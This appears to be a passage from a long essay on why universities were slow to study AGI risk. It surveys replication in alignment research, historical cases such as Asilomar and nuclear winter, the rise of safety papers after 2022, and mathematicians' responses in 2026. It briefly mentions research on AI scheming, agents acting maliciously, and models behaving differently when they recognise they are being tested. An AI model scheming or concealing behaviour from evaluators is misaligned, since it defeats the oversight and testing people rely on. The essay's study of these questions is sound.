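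In a passage that Transformer quotes, Summerfield and colleagues point out that a small, overlapping group of people wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming. Many of them belong to a close community that already expected AGI soon, so they may be inclined to read scheming into ambiguous answers. This is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the experiments, but it isn't evidence that any particular result is wrong. Almost every new subject begins with a few people who believe in it. AI agents have since behaved maliciously outside such experiments, which makes the general concern harder to dismiss but doesn't validate the earlier papers. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk seriously and want better evidence about it. Terrace's example is mildly encouraging, because he found the mistake in a project he had led.

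Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety research needs stricter checking than other AI research because it often has to show that a system won't do something. For example, to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Even then, the model might behave differently in real use if it recognised that it was being tested.

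In a pilot study, Navaie read ten alignment papers to see how much outside checking they had received. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations properly. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of alignment papers that cite such a check runs from 0% to 27.8%. Navaie classified the papers alone and did not compare them with ordinary machine learning papers.

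A bigger problem with the measure is that other teams usually replicate a result after publication, when the original paper can no longer cite them, so even a field with plenty of replication would score badly. The pilot suggests that researchers seldom arrange an outside check before they publish. It doesn't show that nobody checks their results later, or that work from outside universities is less reliable. Navaie plans a larger study with at least 30 papers and a second reader.

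### Should the work move into universities?

The forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that academia should have a role in the field. The poster points out that the public relies on universities to tell knowledge from quackery, and that hard technical problems need experts in machine learning rather than volunteers. Universities also have experienced people who can train newcomers, which the outside community lacks.

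One commenter replied that academia might solve alignment in a hundred years, when we need a solution in ten. Another objected that the problems were vague only because researchers were still looking for the right way to define them. This commenter also doubted that funding a professorship in AGI safety would help, because a university might let its professors carry on as before and add "AGI safety" to its press releases. The commenter thought it would be safer to fund a particular project by a particular professor, whose plans the donor could compare with those of a non-profit.

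A third commenter suggested that the outside community define problems and build benchmarks, and that academics solve them. The precedent was ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that gave researchers a common test, and AlexNet, the neural network that did very well on it in 2012. The comparison is a little awkward because academics built both. Critics of the proposal pointed out that companies had made much of the progress in understanding how neural networks work internally, even though the problem was already well defined. The poster answered that two of the most widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions, LIME and SHAP, came from universities.

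The best place for a project probably depends on what it needs. A mathematician working on off-switches can do well in a department that already understands game theory, where more people can spot a mistake. A team that tests each new model within days of its release would struggle with university hiring rules, as FHI did with its Covid forecasts. Such a team could still get outside checks if a donor paid a university group to repeat its most important experiments. The university would need to give that group credit, though, because carefully replicating someone else's result currently does little for a young academic's chances of tenure.

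## Testing the incentive explanation against cases where scholars did respond

If grants, journals and tenure kept academics away from AGI risk, they should also have kept them away from other frightening possibilities that nobody had yet observed. But biologists in the 1970s and atmospheric scientists in the 1980s worked on such possibilities under much the same rules as AI researchers. Climate scientists did so too, though more slowly.

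### Recombinant DNA, nuclear winter and climate change

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a virus researcher at Cold Spring Harbor, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and called Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying kinds of gene splicing. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, with money from the NIH and the NSF, to decide how to resume the work. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and in 1976 the NIH made this approach binding on its grant holders.

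Nobody had evidence that a spliced organism had hurt anyone, so the risk was as speculative as the one Wiener had warned about. But biologists could investigate it immediately. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, developed a strain of the bacterium that was meant to die outside the laboratory. A team at the NIH later fed mice bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus and found no infections. Raising the alarm doesn't seem to have harmed anyone's career. Berg shared a Nobel prize in 1980, and Mertz, who had given up the original experiment, became a professor.

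Still, Asilomar is a fairly weak test of the incentive explanation. It took a letter, some committee work and a four-day meeting, a much smaller commitment than building a career on an unusual subject. The biologists also wanted to resume their experiments and had reason to fear that politicians would write the rules if the scientists didn't. AI researchers had no such experiments to suspend. In 1975 Stanford had both Berg's laboratory and one of the leading AI laboratories, but nobody there could build a machine that would resist its operators.

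Nuclear winter is a better comparison because it required original research. In 1982 *Ambio*, the environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, invited the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about nuclear war for a special issue. He and John Birks of the University of Colorado worked out that smoke from burning cities and forests could block much of the sunlight. Five American scientists then calculated how far temperatures would fall. Only Carl Sagan, of Cornell, worked at a university; three others were at a NASA research centre, and Richard Turco was at a defence contractor.

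They adapted a computer model that some of them had used to study dust from volcanoes and asteroid impacts. In *Science* in December 1983, they reported that a large nuclear war could cool inland areas to between −15°C and −25°C. The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or the warming effect of the oceans. By 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had used a three-dimensional model to show that the cooling would probably be much milder. Within three years, other scientists could correct an alarming claim about an event that had never happened, because they already had climate models and knew how to criticise them.

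The work was politically risky. NASA managers, nervous about the Reagan administration, made the group withdraw a conference talk in 1982. But Sagan had tenure and a famous television series, and Turco won a MacArthur fellowship in 1986 and later became a professor at UCLA. Research slowed sharply after the Cold War and picked up again only around 2007. Tenure rules can't explain the slowdown, since they had barely changed. Governments had stopped paying for the work and most people had stopped worrying about nuclear war, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

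Climate research began with even less institutional support. Guy Callendar, a steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time, argued in 1938 that carbon dioxide from burning fuel was already warming the planet. Twenty years later, Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began measuring carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano with money from the International Geophysical Year and the US Weather Bureau. Budget cuts stopped the measurements for several months in 1964, and funders later questioned whether routine monitoring counted as basic research, which is the kind of obstacle the incentive explanation predicts. Keeling spent much of his career fighting for money, though he eventually received the National Medal of Science.

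Climate scientists had an advantage over anyone studying AGI risk because they could do useful work on warming without believing it was dangerous. In 1967, a physicist could publish a model of the atmosphere as a contribution to weather science. When governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, it had three decades of measurements and several competing models to assess. Large-scale funding came afterwards, and by the early 1990s the US government was spending around $1 billion a year on research into global environmental change.

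| Subject | Who began the work | Who paid | What they could study | Effect on careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | University biologists doing the experiments | NIH and NSF | Bacteria and mice | Little visible harm |
| Nuclear winter | Two chemists, then a group mostly at NASA | Mainly government employers | Smoke, dust and climate models | Some political pressure, but later honours |
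| Climate change | An amateur, then oceanographers and weather scientists | Science and weather agencies | Temperatures, gases and climate models | Insecure funding, especially for monitoring |
| AGI risk before 2010 | A few mathematicians, then mostly outsiders | Small donors | Arguments and simple mathematical models | Widely feared, but nobody measured it |

So academic incentives didn't prevent research on every kind of catastrophe. They were much less of a problem when an established discipline could treat the catastrophe as an ordinary research question and check the answer. This supports a narrower version of the incentive explanation, in which universities neglected AGI risk because no discipline covered it and there was no accepted method for studying it. It counts against the idea that academics avoid anything speculative or alarming. But these three subjects are well known because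 scholars responded to them. A fair test would also include dangers that academics ignored, and most of those would be hard to find.

### Why safety papers multiplied after 2022

The share of papers about safety at the main AI conferences roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. Over those two years, universities kept the same tenure clock, funding agencies still sent proposals to review panels, and conferences still relied on anonymous referees. NeurIPS had changed one rule earlier. In 2020 it required authors to include a statement on the wider effects of their research, and in 2021 it replaced the statement with a checklist. Safety's share was still only 1.5% in 2023, so the rule seems to have led authors to mention safety in their papers more than to research it.

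New grants don't explain much of the growth, because their timing doesn't match it. Large donors had supported AI safety for years before the surge. Most of the NSF's safety awards came too late to affect many papers in 2024, and Britain's Alignment Project chose its projects only in 2026. Money may have had a more indirect effect, through the prospect of a well-paid safety job at an AI company.

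The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 fits the timing much better. Researchers had finished most papers for the 2023 conferences by about June 2023, so we would expect the biggest reaction in 2024, when safety's share rose to 4.0%. But the new models changed several things at once. They led some researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, to think that advanced AI might come soon. They also made experiments easier, because a student could test for deception by typing questions to a model, or download a smaller model and study its internal workings.

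The mix of topics suggests that easier experiments mattered a lot. Papers on interpretability and red-teaming multiplied, while theoretical papers on goal-seeking agents stayed at a handful a year. If the only change had been in researchers' beliefs about the danger, some should have turned to theory, which had always been cheap. But perhaps they had decided that the old theory didn't apply to language models, which would also be a change of belief.

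Fashion must account for part of the growth in safety papers, because more than a third of their abstracts describe no harm. But the popularity of language models can't be the whole explanation, since the models also made bias and other ethical problems easier to study, and ethics papers grew only as fast as the conferences. It would help to know safety's share of papers on language models alone. If that share stayed flat after 2022, the surge would mostly be a side effect of the models' popularity.

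Incentives can also change when the rules don't, because the rules leave so much to other researchers' opinions. Suppose a conference accepts a paper only if all three referees take its subject seriously. If 30% of possible referees do, the paper has about a 3% chance (0.3³). If 60% do, it has about a 22% chance. Doubling the share of sympathetic referees makes acceptance eight times as likely. Real conferences don't require unanimity, so the true effect would be smaller, but authors who notice the change will also submit more papers. Peer review could have magnified disbelief before 2022 and concern afterwards under the same rules.

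### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians reacted to advanced AI faster than any other academics, and they did so without new tenure rules. Their first organised response came before the biggest shocks. After a conference in Leiden in September 2025, a working group of 16 spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and 4,443 people had signed by late July, according to the Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page.

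The working group worried about plausible but incorrect proofs, and about AI systems that use people's work without credit. It also worried that universities would hire and fund people to work on problems that suit AI, whether or not those problems matter. This reverses the incentive explanation, since these academics feared that their institutions would reward AI too much. The declaration mentions warfare, mass surveillance and environmental damage, but not loss of control or extinction. Its advice to policymakers includes "Don't believe the hype", on the grounds that companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate.

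That advice was soon out of date. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, released *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but argued that solutions matter mainly because they lead to understanding. They wrote that companies were rushing to announce results without a proper account of the ideas or of earlier work. They also worried about students, who learn to do research by working on problems for years.

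Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that one of the signatories, Terence Tao, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. But its writers used "misalignment", a word they borrowed from AI safety, mostly for the gap between what companies want and what mathematicians want. They mentioned "broader alignment issues" affecting society but did not discuss whether people might lose control of AI.

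Other mathematicians disagreed with the medallists about mathematics itself. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen's employer has an interest in the dispute, but his argument is a good reply to the claim that nobody can understand what AI produces. It answers the complaints about credit and training less well.

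A smaller group addressed AGI risk directly. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president. In their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, they expressed "extreme concern" about what the pace of AI development means for humanity and stated that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) wrote that mathematicians should speak up because people often dismiss warnings about AI as company hype, but mathematicians can see the progress for themselves. His argument is convincing about how capable the systems are, but being able to check proofs gives mathematicians no special insight into whether an AI system would try to escape control.

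Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, had publicly declined to sign the first statement. A month later, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explained why he had paid so little attention to extinction, admitting that part of him had been "actively resisting" the subject. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without working to prevent it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because he had heard that nobody could read it and keep eating meat. In January 2025 he had discussed the risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky for three hours, raising objections that he now thinks people who know the subject answered long ago.

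Gowers's career was as secure as any academic's, and he hadn't studied the arguments closely enough to reject them. He avoided the subject partly because he might have found that he was morally obliged to act. None of the usual explanations includes this motive, and surveys of researchers' beliefs wouldn't reveal it. This is only one person's account, though an unusually honest one.

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto went furthest of the medallists. Immediately after receiving his medal in July, he announced that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety. According to Gowers, he did so because he was very worried about extinction and because he no longer saw much future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. The second reason is about incentives, but not the ones that reformers usually discuss. AI had made his old work less rewarding, so he gave up less by leaving it.

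Tsimerman's new institute won't belong to a university. Starting in January 2027, it will hold seminars and working groups like a mathematics department, but it will publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review is too slow, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. "We really aren't interested in credit at all," he said. That attitude is easier for a Fields medallist than for an assistant professor, who may have nothing to show a tenure committee after publishing in lecture notes.

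Young mathematicians were more worried about their jobs. Three graduate students at MIT had planned a small survey of their department, but it spread to almost 60 institutions and drew 268 anonymous replies from graduate students and postdocs. They published the results in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). Nearly 70% of respondents had become less willing to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters said the speed of AI's progress was reducing their motivation, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it. About 17% of respondents nevertheless spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription.

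The survey spread informally, so people who were upset about AI were probably more likely to answer it. Those who said they were less willing to stay also hadn't necessarily decided to leave. But the survey took place before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, so morale may have fallen further since. If many of them leave, some may follow Tsimerman into safety research. They would do so because AI had devalued their training, regardless of what universities rewarded.

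On 15 October, within five weeks of the medallists' statement, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are also backing the effort, which will pay mathematicians to evaluate research that AI has produced, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI alone had 719 manuscripts in its public collection at the time. The money addresses some of the medallists' complaints, but it isn't for research on controlling AI.

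### What universities and governments organised

Universities' official responses to AI have mostly concerned teaching and research tools. *Universities are failing this AI moment* (Blekhman, 2026) summarises a report that an MIT committee spent eight months on. The committee found that take-home essays and problem sets no longer measure what they used to, and that students and teachers increasingly suspect each other of misusing AI. It also warned that professors might replace undergraduate assistants with AI agents, which would leave fewer people trained in research. It wanted the university to give lasting guidance and support rather than leave every instructor to invent a policy.

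Ran Blekhman of the University of Chicago agrees but thinks universities are far too slow. They set up a task force, wait for its report, appoint another committee to carry out the recommendations and test the result in one department, while AI changes within a semester. His examples also show universities contradicting themselves. California State University renewed a $39 million contract for ChatGPT, although 40% of its teachers forbid or discourage AI in class. The contract is worth almost twice the budget of the NSF's programme on safe learning systems.

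University leaders had asked the MIT committee about teaching and research training, so it would be unfair to treat its report as evidence that they dismiss AGI risk. Universities usually leave research topics to their professors, for good reasons. But a university can create a professorship or an institute, and when a question belongs to no department, someone above the departments may need to do so. Blekhman gives no example of this.

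Kevin Munger, writing in Asterisk, defends the slowness that Blekhman criticises. He argues that academics accept lower pay in return for tenure and the freedom it brings, so they will resist administrators or companies that try to impose AI on them. The benefit is that universities sustain projects that almost no company would, such as asking voters the same survey questions for decades. Keeling's carbon dioxide record was a similar project. Such patience would help researchers track how AI changes politics or work over thirty years. But if AGI arrives soon, a thirty-year study will be too late to help prevent a catastrophe.

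Governments started the biggest scholarly effort on the dangers of advanced AI. After a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, they commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila in Montreal provided the administrative staff. The writers had full control over the content but could not recommend particular policies.

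They also narrowed the subject. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the second concentrates on risks from the most capable systems, including loss of control. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

Fewer of the report's writers were academics than its list of senior advisers suggests. Of the 33 who worked under Bengio, 14 listed a university affiliation and another four a public or academic research institute. Most of the others worked for charities and think tanks, including several that formed outside universities because of concern about AI risk. The senior advisers are mostly professors, and some, such as Daron Acemoglu and Thomas Dietterich, have criticised parts of the debate. Reviewing research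 for a government report does little for a tenure case, yet many academics agreed to do it. They seem to have needed an invitation from someone with authority, rather like the economists at the NBER conference on transformative AI.

The IPCC is the obvious model for the *International AI Safety Report*, but it had far more research to draw on. The IPCC's first report came out in 1990, 32 years after Keeling began his measurements. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, 65 years after Wiener's warning, but still had only a few years of experiments on capable systems to assess. Governments can't make up for decades of little research by bringing researchers together quickly.

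### Was older academia bolder?

People who give the incentive explanation often add that scholars of Turing's generation took intellectual risks that their successors can't take. The most widely cited evidence for this decline is *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), who analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They examined whether a new paper leads people to stop citing the work it builds on.

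For each paper, they looked at publications from the next five years and sorted them into those that cite only the paper, those that cite both the paper and its references, and those that cite only its references. The score is then:

CD index = (only the paper − both) / (only the paper + both + only its references)

The disruption score runs from −1, for a paper that every later publication cites together with its references, to 1, for a paper that completely displaces them. Suppose six later publications cite only the paper, four cite it together with its references, and ten cite only the references. The score is (6 − 4) / 20, or 0.1. Park and colleagues found that average scores fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. However, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same, so by their figures science was producing roughly as many breakthroughs as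 before, among many more routine papers.

The decline may be largely an error. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*, found that many papers in the data had no references, usually because the database had failed to record them. If the paper in the example above lost its reference list, all ten publications that cite it would move into the first group, and its score would rise from 0.1 to 1.

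These missing lists are more common for older papers, and that alone can create a false trend. Suppose that papers with complete records always average 0.02, but that 20% of papers in an early year and 2% in a late year are missing their references. The overall average would fall from about 0.22 to 0.04, a drop of more than 80%, even though the science hadn't changed. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers without references, most of the decline disappeared. Park and colleagues replied that a meaningful decline remains after excluding or adjusting for those papers.

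Petersen and colleagues (2024) raised a separate problem in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*. Authors now cite many more works than before, so a later publication that cites a paper is more likely to cite its predecessors too, which lowers the paper's disruption score. The size of any real decline is therefore very uncertain, and it would be unwise to base an argument about universities on it.

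Even a large decline would be weak evidence about AGI. The index measures how other researchers cite a paper, not how strange or risky its subject was. A paper on a risky subject would not score highly if everyone ignored it, while a new laboratory method could score very highly even if no one took a risk to develop it. Foster and colleagues measured risk-taking more directly and found that biomedical scientists' choices hardly changed between 1983 and 2008.

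*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Johan Chu and James Evans, 2021) offers a different reason to expect stagnation. Chu and Evans studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that as a field publishes more each year, citations concentrate on papers that are already famous. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received about 9% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 17% when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too many papers to read fall back on well-known ones, so a new idea has less chance of spreading gradually.

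Safety research doesn't fit this mechanism well, though the mechanism doesn't depend on tenure or grant panels and could make it harder for a small subject to gain attention in a field as crowded as machine learning. Safety research grew fastest while the conferences were nearly tripling in size. In 1965, when AI was a tiny field with few famous papers to compete with, almost nobody followed up Good's article on the intelligence explosion.
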